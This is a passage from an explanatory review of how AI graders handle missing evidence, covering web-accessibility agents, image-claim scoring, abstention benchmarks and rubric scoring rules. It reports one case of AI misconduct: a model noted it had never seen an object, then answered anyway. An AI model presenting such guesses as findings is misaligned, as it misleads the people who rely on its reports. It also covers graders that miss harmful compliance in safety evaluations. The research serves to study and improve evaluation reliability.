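The researchers then removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The full procedure still gave a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims, only slightly fewer than the single model's 43. It had little guessing to prevent, because the single model already abstained on 86% of the claims. The single model's instructions listed "not enough information" as a possible answer, and the passages it received were about something else. Both conditions made abstaining easier, and neither was present when Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 8% of the incomplete Colorado cases. There, the basic prompt required a determination, and the text covered everything except the missing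 facts.

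## Whether to abstain or look again: graders of images and web pages

The graders in the Colorado tests had only the file, but a grader of web pages can often gather more evidence. For example, one criterion is that a keyboard user must be able to leave every menu on a page. A screenshot can't show whether the page meets it, so the gate that Fliti and colleagues built would rightly block a verdict. But the page still works, so software can open the menu, press Tab and record where the *focus* goes, meaning which control will receive the next key press.

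Another observation is worth making if the chance that it settles the criterion, multiplied by the value of settling it, outweighs the time and computation it takes. For the menu, the chance is high and looking again takes little computing time. If a worker's head is outside the frame in an old photograph of a building site, zooming in can't show whether the worker wore a helmet, so the grader should abstain. A grader also has to recognise that something is missing before it looks for more, and it may misread what it finds.

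### Agents that operate the page

*Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) compared graders that could operate a page with graders that could only read it. It used expert audit reports that the Library Accessibility Alliance had commissioned on scholarly websites. Each of its 250 records pairs one of 24 saved pages, from 11 platforms, with one of 40 criteria. The experts had reported a violation for 78 of the records, and the researchers counted the other 172 as passes because the experts had reported none.

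The researchers wrote a separate instruction file for each criterion and gave it to an agent running GPT-5.5. The agent could inspect the page's code, measure contrast, take screenshots and send key presses, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. For the criterion "No Keyboard Trap", the agent began by running a script that activates tabs, radio buttons and dropdown menus and records how the focus moves.

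A vision-language model that could not interact with the page received a screenshot and the *accessibility tree*, the browser's list of each element's role, name and state for assistive software. It listed the criteria it judged the page to violate. A second version also received hints, such as the number of images with no name. A third version judged one criterion at a time, with a hint, and could answer "undetermined". The last grader was axe-core, a rule-based checker.

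| Grader | Violations found (of 78) | False alarms (of 172) | Abstentions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| axe-core | 28 | 3 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Model without interaction | 52 | 33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Model with hints | 58 | 33 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Model judging one criterion at a time | 46 | 28 | 92 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Agents operating the page | 67 | 53 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

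Only the model judging one criterion at a time could abstain, so the other graders' zeros under "Abstentions" don't mean that they had enough evidence. The agents had to report either a violation or no violation unless their run failed. If axe-core or either of the other models did not mention a criterion, that counted as a pass.

Operating the page helped much more with some criteria than with others. "Keyboard" requires every function to work without a mouse, and "Focus Order" requires the focus to move in a sensible sequence. "Info and Relationships" requires the code to reflect the page's visible structure, such as its headings.

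| Criterion | Violations | axe-core | Model without interaction | One criterion at a time | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| No Keyboard Trap | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Focus Order | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Info and Relationships | 17 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| Alternative text and other non-text content | 8 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Contrast | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The agents found nine of the ten violations of the two keyboard criteria, while the model without interaction wrongly graded all ten as compliant. The model that could abstain did so on all seven records for "No Keyboard Trap" and on 11 for "Keyboard", which is reasonable when it has only a screenshot. The agents had no advantage over that model on alternative text and contrast, where the evidence is mostly visible.

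The two keyboard criteria account for only 18 of the 92 abstentions, and some of the rest were needless. On "Info and Relationships", the model that could abstain missed seven of the 17 violations. It wrongly passed only five records in the whole test, so it abstained on at least two of those seven. The model with hints found all 17 from the same kind of input.

### Recall with and without the declined records

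The model abstained on 92 records, which included 27 of the 78 violations. It found 46 of the 51 violations it did judge, for a recall of 0.90. Recall falls to 0.59 (46/78) if abstentions count as misses. The 0.90 is not directly comparable with the agents' 0.86 because the model selected which records to judge. On the same 51 violations, the agents and the model without interaction each found 42, and the model with hints found 45.

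Subtracting these counts from the totals shows that, of the 27 violations the model declined to judge, the agents found 25, the model with hints found 13 and the model without interaction found 10. So most of the abstentions were on records where another observation would have helped.

An auditor could therefore keep this model's verdicts and send only its abstentions to the agents. In this test, that would have found 46 + 25 = 71 of the 78 violations, a recall of 0.91, which is higher than the model or the agents achieved alone. The precision could be from 0.47 to 0.72, because the published totals don't show how many of the agents' 53 false alarms were on records the model abstained on.

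Sending only the 92 declined records to the agents would also save money. In a later run with GPT-5.5, the agents cost about $64 for all 250 records, compared with $15 for the model judging one criterion at a time. If the declined records cost the average amount, both steps together would cost about $39. Mishra and colleagues propose a similar sequence of cheap checks followed by targeted browser operations, but they did not test it.

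### What the expert reports leave open

The precision figures depend on 172 labels that the researchers inferred from the lack of a reported violation. An expert may have reported no violation because the page had none, or because nobody checked that page for that criterion. The Library Accessibility Alliance says its audits find some barriers but not all. Shah and colleagues saw graders make the same kind of inference from an incomplete record.

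Mishra and colleagues flagged 27 of the agents' 53 false alarms as possible violations that the reports had omitted. If all 27 were real, the agents' precision would rise from 0.56 to 0.78 and their recall from 0.86 to 0.90. These figures are upper estimates for those 27, because the researchers reviewed the agents' own reports, screenshots and logs, not the saved pages.

Recall may be too high for a different reason. A saved page is disconnected from the live service, so it loses some of its behaviour. The researchers flagged ten violations that depend on this lost behaviour. Their recall figures without these ten imply that the agents were still credited with finding seven of them, and the model without interaction with five. Some of these credits may come from a different violation of the same criterion on the same page, since the scoring compares only the criterion. Any others were unsupported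 verdicts that happened to match the report, and the agents did not have the option to answer "cannot tell".

Agents can also misread a new observation. The script that detects keyboard traps flags controls that keep the focus, but a selected radio button normally does this, and the user can leave it with the right key. An agent has to try the proper exit keys before concluding that the button is a trap.

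### Testing whether a claim depends on the image

Nobody can operate a photograph, but a grader can still enlarge or alter it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, start by measuring whether a model's claim depends on the image at all. For an image *x* and a claim *c*, the score is

*s*(*x*, *c*) = ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(∅),

where ℓ(*x*) is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the words of the claim given the image, and ℓ(∅) is the same average given an all-black picture. Suppose the claim is "there is a chair in the room". If it is as probable with the black picture as with the photograph, the model is relying on what rooms usually contain. If it becomes much less probable, something in the photograph supports it. An auditor with access to a grader's probabilities could run the same test on its verdicts.

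The researchers applied the score to 1,440 claims about which objects appear in photographs, half of them true, using LLaVA-1.5, an older open model. The system asserts a claim if its score is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. The true claim scored higher in 84% of random pairs of one true and one false claim. Many false claims still scored high, so keeping errors to 5% of asserted claims required a strict threshold, and the system could assert only 18% of all claims. When errors could make up 20% of asserted claims, it could assert 40% of all claims.

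The 18% coverage is better than it seems, because half the claims were false and even a perfect score would let the system assert only about 53% of all claims at that limit. The system asserted about a third of the true claims. It cannot reject claims, so its abstentions include false claims that a grader could have failed. However, the 18% was measured on these particular claims. With a statistical guarantee for new claims, similar to the one Jung and colleagues developed, coverage was 14% on a second set of 3,000 claims.

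Replacing the whole image with black doesn't show which part of it mattered, so for 800 true claims the researchers blacked out only the object. This made the claims less probable on average, while blacking out an area of the same size elsewhere in the image did not.

Claims about position need a different alteration. Removing the image lowers the probability of "the cup is left of the plate" and "the cup is right of the plate" by about the same amount, so the score ranked the true claim higher in only 57% of pairs. Mirroring the photograph makes a true claim about left and right false, so a model that has read the positions should give the claim a lower probability. Scoring by this change raised the figure to 77%. Turning photographs upside down to test "above" and "below" did no better than chance, which Xu and colleagues attribute to upside-down scenes being too unlike the model's training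 images.

### Adding a second look

For borderline claims, the system zooms in on five parts of the image and keeps the highest probability from the original and the five crops. A small object that was hard to see in the full photograph may be clear in a crop. Crops on a fixed grid raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 82% to 86%, and crops chosen by CLIP, a second model that matches images to text, raised it to 88%.

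Keeping the highest of several values can only raise a claim's score, even when the claim is false. When the system kept its old threshold after the second look, it exceeded the error limit in all 300 random splits of the data. The researchers therefore set the threshold using scores that already include the second look.

| Permitted error rate | Claims asserted without a second look | Claims asserted with a second look |
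|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6% |
| 10% | 23% | 32% |
| 20% | 28% | 42% |

The guarantee applies to both columns. At 5%, the second look reduced coverage because a stricter correction, to account for choosing which scores count as borderline, was required to keep the guarantee. With the same correction applied to both, coverage at 5% is 4% without the second look and 6% with it. An auditor who needs very few errors would gain little from the second look.

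The method also worked on the model's own claims. When LLaVA described 1,563 photographs, about a fifth of the sampled claims about objects were false. At a permitted error rate of 10%, the second look raised the share of claims the system could assert from 24% to 34%.

Zooming helps only if the evidence is already in the image. Enlarging the screenshot of the menu doesn't help, because checking the criterion requires pressing a key.

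### Models that stop looking too early

The 2026 benchmark *Seeking in Space* has models explore a scene and then answer questions about it, to test whether they recognise when they should keep looking. A good model would decline a question only if it had not found the evidence. GPT-6.1 Terra came closest to this, and it also rejected 84.1% of the unanswerable questions. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku declined only 32% to 42% of the questions whose evidence they had not found, and Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet almost never declined. GLM-4.6V declined about 30% of questions whether or not it had seen the evidence.

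In 37.4% of its runs, Opus wrote that it had never seen an object and then answered anyway. In one note, it wrote "table never seen, so Q2 and Q3 are guesses". He and Chen found a similar gap in a model's activations, but here it is visible in the text. The scoring encourages guessing, since declining an answerable question earns no points, and Opus got the highest exploration score without rejecting any question. Even on a route that showed it everything except the missing object, Opus rejected only 9 of 63 unanswerable questions.

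An auditor could use such notes. If a program found "never seen" in a grader's working, it could send the grader back to look, or record "cannot tell" if there was nowhere left to look.

### Blank images and natural gaps

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, asked ten models 1,721 questions about short videos of everyday activities. The videos settled 661 of the questions, offered no useful evidence on 631, and contained a clue to the other 429. In one video with a clue, a worker scrapes a patch of floor next to a finished section. The video ends before the next step, but the finished section suggests what it will be.

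When the prompt only asked for an answer, the models declined to answer between 3% and 48% of the unanswerable questions. Some were better at noticing that the whole video was wrong or missing.

| Share declined without an invitation to abstain | Blank clip | Clip of something else | Natural gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 73% | 59% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 43% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3% | 20% | 12% |
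| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 0% | 0% | 3% |

A benchmark that blanks out its images can therefore make a model look more careful than it is, just as fixed phrases did for the text classifiers that Qiu and colleagues trained. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that, on 2,079 image and text questions, models abstained when evidence was absent but tried to reconcile evidence that was degraded or contradictory.

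Some models answer questions about an image even when the image is missing. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), three open models never refused a question after the researchers removed the image. Gemma 4 31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial layout but only 21 of 700 counting questions. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026), no model scored above 55% on both abstention precision and abstention recall for spatial questions where something blocked the view.

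The type of missing evidence also affected how often models declined in the video test, even when the prompt let them answer, guess or decline. InternVL3.5-8B declined 56% of the unanswerable questions when the relevant detail was too small or blurred, but only 14% when the event happened before or after the clip. Seven of the eight open models declined least often on this second type. GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not have this weakness. It would be serious in a web audit, because a screenshot also doesn't show what happens after a key press.

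### When the evidence is partial

Evidence can also be partial, as in the clue questions. With the plain prompt, the models gave the answer that the clue supported in 77% of these cases, but presented it as a guess in only 1%. Offering all three responses raised the share of unanswerable questions they declined by 28 to 85 percentage points, but it also made some models decline questions with a useful clue. Qwen3-VL-8B declined 51% of those and correctly guessed on under 2%.

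Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B in two ways that differed only in the target responses for the 147 training examples with a clue. When the target was a refusal, the trained model declined 92% of the clue questions, and its refusals of answerable questions rose from 3% to 16%. When the target was a hedged guess that named the clue, correct guesses rose from under 2% to 40%, with no rise in refusals of answerable questions. In an audit, a hedged guess is most useful for deciding what to look at next, and it should not count as a pass or fail.

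An image may also settle only part of a criterion. Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Knowing What Not to Answer*, tested this with pairs of questions about the same photograph. One question asked only for something the photograph couldn't show, such as the brand name on a distant jar. The other also asked for something visible, such as the jar's shape, and a response counted as correct only if it answered that part and declined the rest.

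| Share handled correctly, hidden detail alone / with a visible part | Plain question | With guidance on when to decline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58% / 48% | 67% / 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% / 39% | 75% / 74% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80% / 50% | 93% / 87% |

The models did worse on things that a scene suggests but cannot confirm, such as how two people are related. GPT-5 got 34% of these right without guidance and 57% with it. Guidance nearly closed the gap between single and combined questions, so an auditor may get much of the benefit of asking about each part of a criterion separately by telling the grader to give a verdict on each part.

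### Done or not done

Some visual audits don't let the grader abstain or look again. In *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026), vision-language models judge whether a *computer-use agent*, a program that operates a computer by clicking and typing, has completed its task. The grader sees the instruction and one final screenshot, and answers "done" or "not done" with a confidence score. If the task was to save a report in a particular folder and the screenshot shows only the desktop, the correct verdict is "cannot tell", but the grader has to guess.

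GPT-4o's grades matched the benchmarks' own record of success on 91% of tasks on macOS, 77% on Linux and 71% on Windows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's grades matched on 89%, 79% and 75%. Both models are old, but a newer one would be given the same screenshots.

These scores don't show whether a grader misread the screenshot or the screenshot lacked the evidence. GPT-4o would score 71% if every screenshot contained the answer and it misread 29% of them. It would also score 71% if 53% of the tasks were undecidable from the screenshot, it guessed right on half of those, and it judged 95% of the others correctly. A better model would help in the first case, but the second would require another observation. Sumyk and Kosovan do not measure how many errors come from each cause, though they note that many tasks depend on hidden system state or on changes that one screenshot may miss.

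The confidence scores might have shown which tasks could not be judged from the screenshot, but the published figures are inconsistent. On Windows, GPT-4o's confidence had an average squared error of 0.091, with a standard deviation across tasks of 0.006. If the cut-off between "done" and "not done" is 0.5, every wrong verdict has a squared error of at least 0.25. With 29% of the verdicts wrong, the standard deviation would have to be at least 0.1, not 0.006.

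Sumyk and Kosovan suggest treating disagreement between graders as a sign that a task needs more evidence. That is sensible, but it would miss tasks on which the graders make the same guess.

Other systems inspect the computer instead. The verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026) runs after the agent finishes. It chooses each check based on earlier results and stops when it has settled the essential requirements or used up its budget. Its verdict can be success, fail or abstain. If the verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) finds no clear evidence at first, it goes back through earlier screenshots. If those are not enough, it queries the system directly, for example by running a command to check a file. In the example of the saved report, either verifier could open the folder.

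### Safety rules with three labels

CompliVision, a dataset for checking photographs against safety rules, has a "not applicable" label but none specifically for missing evidence. Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *General Hazard Detection*, collected 3,006 photographs of traffic, construction sites and warehouses and paired each with five sets of rules. Of the 15,030 pairs, 3,567 are labelled "complied", 2,393 "violated" and 9,070 "not applicable".

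Annotators were instructed to label protective equipment "not applicable" when a worker's head is outside the picture, just as they would for a picture with no workers. Scaffolding gets the same label when a site needs it but none is visible. The correct answers therefore contain the same confusion between "not present" and "cannot tell" that the stripped PDF can cause. A grader that replied "I can't see whether this worker has a helmet" would have to change its answer to "not applicable" to be marked correct.

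The annotators labeled other undecidable cases "complied". If any part of a crane was visible, they assumed compliance unless they saw a clear violation. But the crane rules forbid the operator to use a phone and other workers to stand under a suspended load, and a photograph of the top of a crane can't show whether anyone is doing either. The forklift rules include speed limits, and no still photograph can show whether a forklift is obeying them. In warehouses, a person climbing a ladder must keep one hand on it, so the annotators assumed that anyone carrying something on a ladder was standing still.

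After training on these labels, the open model LLaVA matched them on 90% of the traffic pairs, 91% of the construction pairs and 83% of the warehouse pairs. It did so partly by learning the annotators' assumptions, so it may pass a distant crane because it learned to from the labels. The scores also overstate the model's ability, because "not applicable" is so common that a program that always gave that answer would be right on 60% of all pairs. Before training, by comparison, LLaVA was right on 40% of the construction pairs and 39% of the warehouse pairs.

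Ng and colleagues have the model report its confidence, and they send uncertain cases to a person during training. But that person sees the same photograph and must choose from the same three labels. On a real site, somebody could move the camera until the worker's head was in the frame, but the label "not applicable" gives them no reason to do so.

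## How abstentions change the result of an audit

An audit usually produces a single figure, such as the share of requirements a document meets. If the grader abstains on some requirements, someone has to decide how to count those abstentions. In the web tests by Mishra and colleagues, that decision alone changed one model's recall from 0.90 to 0.59. Guesses also change the figure, but are harder to correct for because the log records them as ordinary verdicts.

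### Four ways to score an abstention

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe the open-source grading program that they also used in their comparison of decision models. It puts each criterion to a language model separately and combines the verdicts into a score from 0 to 1. Criterion *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ, which is positive for something desirable and negative for a fault. Its value *v*ᵢ is 1 if the thing described is present and 0 if it is absent. The score is

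score = Σ *v*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / *W*₊,

where *W*₊ is the sum of the positive weights. The program raises results below 0 to 0 and lowers results above 1 to 1.

The user chooses one of four strategies for criteria that the grader can't assess. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and the grader finds six met and two unmet but can't assess the other two.

| Strategy | Treatment of the two open criteria | Score | Result with a pass mark of 65% |
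|---|---|---|---|
| SKIP (the default) | Left out of both sums | 6/8 = 75% | Pass |
| ZERO | Value of 0 | 6/10 = 60% | Fail |
| PARTIAL | Value of 0.5, which the user can change | 7/10 = 70% | Pass |
| FAIL | Counted as failures | 6/10 = 60% | Fail |

With complete evidence, the score could range from 60% (both open criteria unmet) to 80% (both met). Whether the document passes depends on the strategy, even though every verdict stays the same.

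Each strategy assumes something about the missing evidence. SKIP assumes that the open criteria are met at the same rate as the others: (6 + 2 × 0.75)/10 = 75%. This is reasonable when the gaps are random, for instance because a scanner skipped a few pages. ZERO assumes that none of the open criteria is met. Some tools apply ZERO without offering a choice. According to the RCampus help page *Unscored rubric criteria*, a criterion without a score earns zero points, whether the student did no work on it or the teacher chose not to grade it.

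SKIP produces odd scores when little evidence is left. If the grader can assess only one of the ten criteria and finds it met, the score is 100%. If it can't assess any of them, the program sets the score to 0, the same as for a document that failed every criterion. In both cases, the reader needs the number of abstentions to interpret the score.

For multiple-choice criteria, the program also treats "not applicable" as an abstention. This is harmless under SKIP, but under ZERO a report with no video would lose points on a criterion about captions, even though W3C's audit procedure would count it as satisfied. An auditor who wants to use ZERO therefore has to separate "not present" from "cannot tell" first.

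### Abstentions on penalty criteria

ZERO and FAIL give the same score in the table because all the weights are positive. A penalty criterion describes a fault, so a value of 0 means the fault is absent. Rao and Callison-Burch give a sample rubric for an essay on the Industrial Revolution, with four positive criteria worth 80 points in total and a deduction of 15 for errors. Suppose an essay meets all four, but the grader can't tell whether it contains errors. ZERO deducts nothing, so the essay scores 80/80, or 100%.

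The documentation describes FAIL as treating "cannot assess" as failure. For a penalty, failure means that the fault is present, so FAIL should set the value to 1 and give (80 − 15)/80 = 81%. The description is so short that it could be read another way, so an auditor who relies on FAIL should try it on a test case first.

SKIP also gives this essay 100%, because *W*₊ does not include penalties. But SKIP is not always lenient. If a rubric has only penalties, the score starts at 1 and falls in proportion to the penalties incurred. If there are two equal penalties, and the essay incurs one and the grader can't assess the other, SKIP gives 0% and ZERO gives 50%.

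Promptfoo, a tool for testing language-model applications, handles a similar problem when checking that an AI agent did *not* reach a forbidden goal. Such a check reverses the judging model's verdict. If the judge's reply is unreadable, Promptfoo reports a failure without reversing it, so an unreadable reply can't produce a pass.

### Leaving out unfavourable facts

SKIP also gives authors a reason to withhold evidence. Suppose a complete file meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria and violates three, for a score of 70%. If the author removes the pages that show the violations, the grader correctly answers "cannot tell" on those three. The score then rises to 100% (7/7) under SKIP and 85% (8.5/10) under PARTIAL, but stays at 70% under ZERO.

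Withholding the evidence for a criterion raises the score under SKIP whenever the criterion's value is below the average of the others, and under PARTIAL whenever it is below 0.5. ZERO removes this incentive on positive criteria and gives authors a reason to supply every favourable fact they have, but they can still gain by hiding a fault that carries a penalty. Only FAIL, read as the worst case, removes that incentive too.

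The argument against ZERO and FAIL is that the author may not be to blame for the missing evidence. If the auditor's conversion program dropped the image descriptions from a PDF, a score of zero would penalize the author for a fault in the auditor's software. In that case, the auditor should check the original file. A zero is easier to defend when the author was asked for a document and refused to supply it. The log therefore needs a reason for each abstention, because the verdict alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

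### When every criterion must be met

Many audits require the document to meet every criterion rather than reach a pass mark. One well-supported failure then means the document fails, even if evidence for other criteria is missing. If there are no failures, a single "cannot tell" leaves the result undecided.

Guessing does more damage in an audit that requires every criterion to be met than in a weighted score. Suppose a document meets 45 of 50 criteria and the other five are undecidable. A grader that tosses a coin for each of the five has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of failing the document. A grader that passes all five will certify the document without enough evidence. The correct result is "cannot tell", with a list of the five criteria to check.

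### What guesses do to a compliance rate

The four strategies apply only when the grader abstains. Rao and Callison-Burch's default prompt lets the grader abstain for problems such as missing attachments or garbled text, but not when it "can make a reasonable inference". With such a prompt, the grader may give ordinary verdicts on many of the items that lack evidence, and those verdicts count toward the score.

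In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, 800 are decidable and 200 are not. Of the 800, 480 comply. The grader makes no mistakes on the decidable cases, so only its treatment of the other 200 affects the result.

| Treatment of the 200 undecidable cases | Reported compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Abstains on all, and the auditor skips them | 480/800 = 60% |
| Fails 150 and passes 50 | 530/1,000 = 53% |
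| Fails 50 and passes 150 | 630/1,000 = 63% |

The evidence shows only that the true rate is between 48%, if none of the 200 complies, and 68%, if all of them do. The second and third graders differ by ten points only because one tends to guess compliance and the other noncompliance, as real models did in the PDF and medical tests.

A larger sample makes the audit look more precise but doesn't narrow the range of possible true rates. For a random sample of 1,000 cases, the usual 95% margin of error around 53% is about three points. With 100,000 cases, it shrinks to 0.3 points. But if a fifth of the new cases are also undecidable and the grader guesses in the same proportions, it will still report 53%, and the true rate could still be anywhere from 48% to 68%. The width of that range equals the share of undecidable cases, which doesn't depend on sample size.

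Checking one grader against another is not much better. If both fail the same 150 cases, they agree on all 1,000. Even if they guess independently, each failing three-quarters of the undecidable cases, they agree on 62.5% of those and 92.5% of the whole set. Their kappa is then 0.85, which most readers would take as strong evidence of reliability. The comparison of decision models and language models found that real graders share more of their mistakes than independent ones would. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend that people review cases on which the graders disagree, and note that a panel of different models doesn't automatically remove a bias they share.

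### When the grader abstains on some cases and guesses on others

Most graders in the earlier tests abstained on some undecidable cases and guessed on others. Suppose that a grader abstains on 80 of the 200 undecidable cases, fails 90 and passes 30, and never abstains on a decidable case. Its log shows 510 passes, 410 failures and 80 abstentions. An auditor who has only the log can count the abstentions first as failures and then as passes, which gives a range of 51% to 59%. The true rate could be 65%, which is outside that range, because the log records the 120 guesses as ordinary passes and failures.

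To correct for this, the auditor has to test the grader on cases that are known to be undecidable. If it abstains on 40% of them, the 80 abstentions imply about 80/0.4 = 200 undecidable cases and therefore 120 guesses. The auditor also needs to know what share of the guesses are passes. Without that, anywhere from none to all of the 120 could be among the 510 passes, and the range widens to between 39% and 71%. If the test shows that a quarter of the guesses are passes, about 30 of the 510 passes are unsupported, and the range returns to 48% to 68%.

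The correction is more complicated for a grader that also abstains on decidable cases. If *r* is its abstention recall, *o* its over-abstention rate and *A* the number of abstentions among *N* cases, the estimated number of undecidable cases is

*U* = (*A* − *oN*) / (*r* − *o*).

If a grader abstains on 40% of incomplete files (*r* = 0.4) and 5% of complete ones (*o* = 0.05), and it abstains on 120 of 1,000 cases, the estimated number of incomplete files is *U* = (120 − 0.05 × 1,000)/(0.4 − 0.05) = 200. The estimate becomes useless as *r* approaches *o*, because the grader then abstains about as often on complete files as on incomplete ones.

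### Counting how often a grader uses each label

Counting how often the grader uses each label is a check that takes much less work. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) shows how a missing label can change a result. Eight graders read the same 900 chatbot replies to harmful requests and labelled each one "refuse", "evasive", "comply" or "gibberish". "Comply" is the dangerous outcome because it means the chatbot gave the harmful information.

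One grader, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled none of the 900 replies in one set "comply", so by its labels the chatbot complied with no harmful requests. The reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 128 of those replies "comply". Llama labelled 96 of the 128 "evasive" and 32 "refuse". The two graders still agreed on 78.0% of all the replies, because the reference grader labelled 71.6% of them "refuse". A program that always answered "refuse" would have agreed with the reference grader nearly as often as Llama did.

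Small models from three other developers had the same fault to varying degrees. On those 128 replies, Mistral 7B also never answered "comply", while Gemma 2 9B gave that answer five times and Qwen3-8B 42 times. Bin Safi also tried taking the majority of three answers from each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but this changed the number of "comply" labels by at most three per grader. Size alone doesn't explain the fault, since the smaller of two OpenAI models from the same release used the label about as often as the larger one. The small graders seem to overlook the content of a reply and react to its style, which the definition of "evasive" mentions. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by changing the prompt.

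The reference grader was not fully reliable either. When people labelled a sample of the replies, their labels implied that the chatbot had complied about 28% of the time, while the reference grader's labels for the same replies implied 15%.

Bin Safi turned the label counts into a warning rule. The rule flags a grader that uses a label no more than a third as often as another grader does, if the other grader uses it for at least 10% of the replies. A single model that overuses a label can cause false warnings, so a later version ignores incompetent graders and compares each grader with the second most frequent user of the label. On one set, a weak model answered "comply" 435 times. The first version would have flagged any grader that gave that answer 145 times or fewer, including a sound one that gave it 110 times.

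The same rule could check how often graders answer "cannot tell". In the PDF tests by Kumar and colleagues, the five models abstained on about 34, 30, 20, 15 and 0 of the 35 undecidable documents. Counting only those abstentions, the threshold is a third of 30, or 10. The rule would flag Llama 3.2, which never abstained on them, but not Claude 3.5, which guessed on 20. It can catch a grader that almost never uses the label, but it will miss one that uses it half as often as it should. It also flags nothing when all the graders guess, or when fewer than 10% of the cases are undecidable.

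### Replies that the software cannot read

After a grader replies, a program looks for the verdict in the text. If it finds none, a fallback rule decides what to record. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examines such rules in eight published multiple-choice benchmarks for vision-language models. Three of the programs choose the option whose spelling is closest to the reply, two choose at random, and one always records "yes". Another has a language model extract the answer first and then chooses the closest option. Only one counts an unreadable reply as wrong, which the paper calls abstaining.

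In one example, a model was asked whether an industrial part was defective and replied only that the object was a nail. The program compared the spelling of this reply with "Yes" and "No", matched it to "Yes" and marked it correct. The researchers used two rules to score the same stored replies to 1,670 questions from this benchmark.

| Model | Unreadable replies | Accuracy, closest option recorded | Accuracy, unreadable replies counted as wrong |
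|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 29% | 65.6% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37% | 74.1% | 52.2% |

The two rules gave identical scores for the three models that always replied with a clear letter. Neither rule scored the other two models accurately. People who read 110 of the unreadable replies found that the model had committed to an answer in only 23% of them, but the closest-option rule had marked 72% as correct. Counting every unreadable reply as wrong was too strict, because 17% stated the correct answer in words.

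An audit program can turn a grader's abstention into a verdict. A grader that has to answer "pass" or "fail" may instead write that the file has no payslip for March. A program that matches each answer to the closest option would turn that sentence into a verdict, and one that defaults to "fail" would record a violation that the grader never found. In either case the unsupported verdict would come from the software, even though the grader's answer identified the missing payslip.

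A scoring program can also misread a clear reply. One reasoning model always gave a readable answer, but it repeated the options while it worked through the question. It scored 78.4% when the program took the last letter in the text and 68.9% when the program took the first. The benchmark's scoring files include both versions. The same error could occur with a grader that mentions "pass" in its reasoning but concludes with "cannot tell".

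Hasan and Lwowski recommend reporting how often the fallback rule applies and giving the score under at least two rules. For an audit, it would be safer still to rerun the grader after an unreadable reply and record "no verdict" if the second reply is also unreadable. "No verdict" should be kept separate from "cannot tell", because the file may contain all the evidence.

### How financial auditors report missing evidence

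In financial auditing, International Standard on Auditing 705 covers this situation. It distinguishes between auditors who found errors in a company's accounts and auditors who could not obtain enough evidence. In both cases, the auditor considers whether the actual or possible errors are *pervasive*, meaning that they are not confined to particular items, affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures that are essential to understanding the accounts.

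| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not obtain enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A qualified opinion approves the accounts except for a stated matter. An adverse opinion states that the accounts are wrong as a whole. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion. The auditor must explain the reason for any of these. If the company's managers are withholding evidence, the auditor must ask them to stop and must also try to get the evidence another way. If that fails and the possible effects on the accounts are pervasive, the auditor should resign where practicable and lawful, and otherwise issue a disclaimer. A company therefore can't get a clean report by withholding evidence, whereas under SKIP it can.

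An automated audit could make the same distinction by checking whether the missing evidence could change the result. The document with ten criteria scores between 60% and 80%. If the pass mark is 55%, the document passes regardless of the two open criteria, so the report can certify it and list those criteria as exceptions. If the pass mark is 65%, the outcome depends on the missing evidence, and the report should not give a result. This works only if the grader notices what is missing, because a range based on two abstentions is too narrow if the grader also guessed on three other criteria.

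Safety engineers also treat missing evidence as something to report and deal with. The University of York's *3.2.2 Managing assurance deficits* calls a gap in what is known about a system an "assurance deficit". According to the guidance, some gaps will always remain, but engineers should make sure that the known ones don't create an unacceptable risk.

### Scoring what a company has not written down

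A score of zero is fair when a criterion is about the document itself and the document doesn't address it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to the policies in which 12 AI companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. It scores each policy on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives 0% for any criterion the policy doesn't mention. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, not the version it released in February 2026.

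Skipping the unmentioned criteria would have defeated the audit's purpose, since a company could score well by promising one thing clearly and omitting the rest. Outsiders also can't hold a company to a commitment it hasn't stated.

The scores don't show what the companies do in practice. Seven of the 12 scored 0% on internal audit, but some of them may still have internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrate companies with strong practices but sparse documents. It can also overrate companies that don't keep their promises. The researchers point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on the model, although it had committed in its policy to sharing evaluation results.

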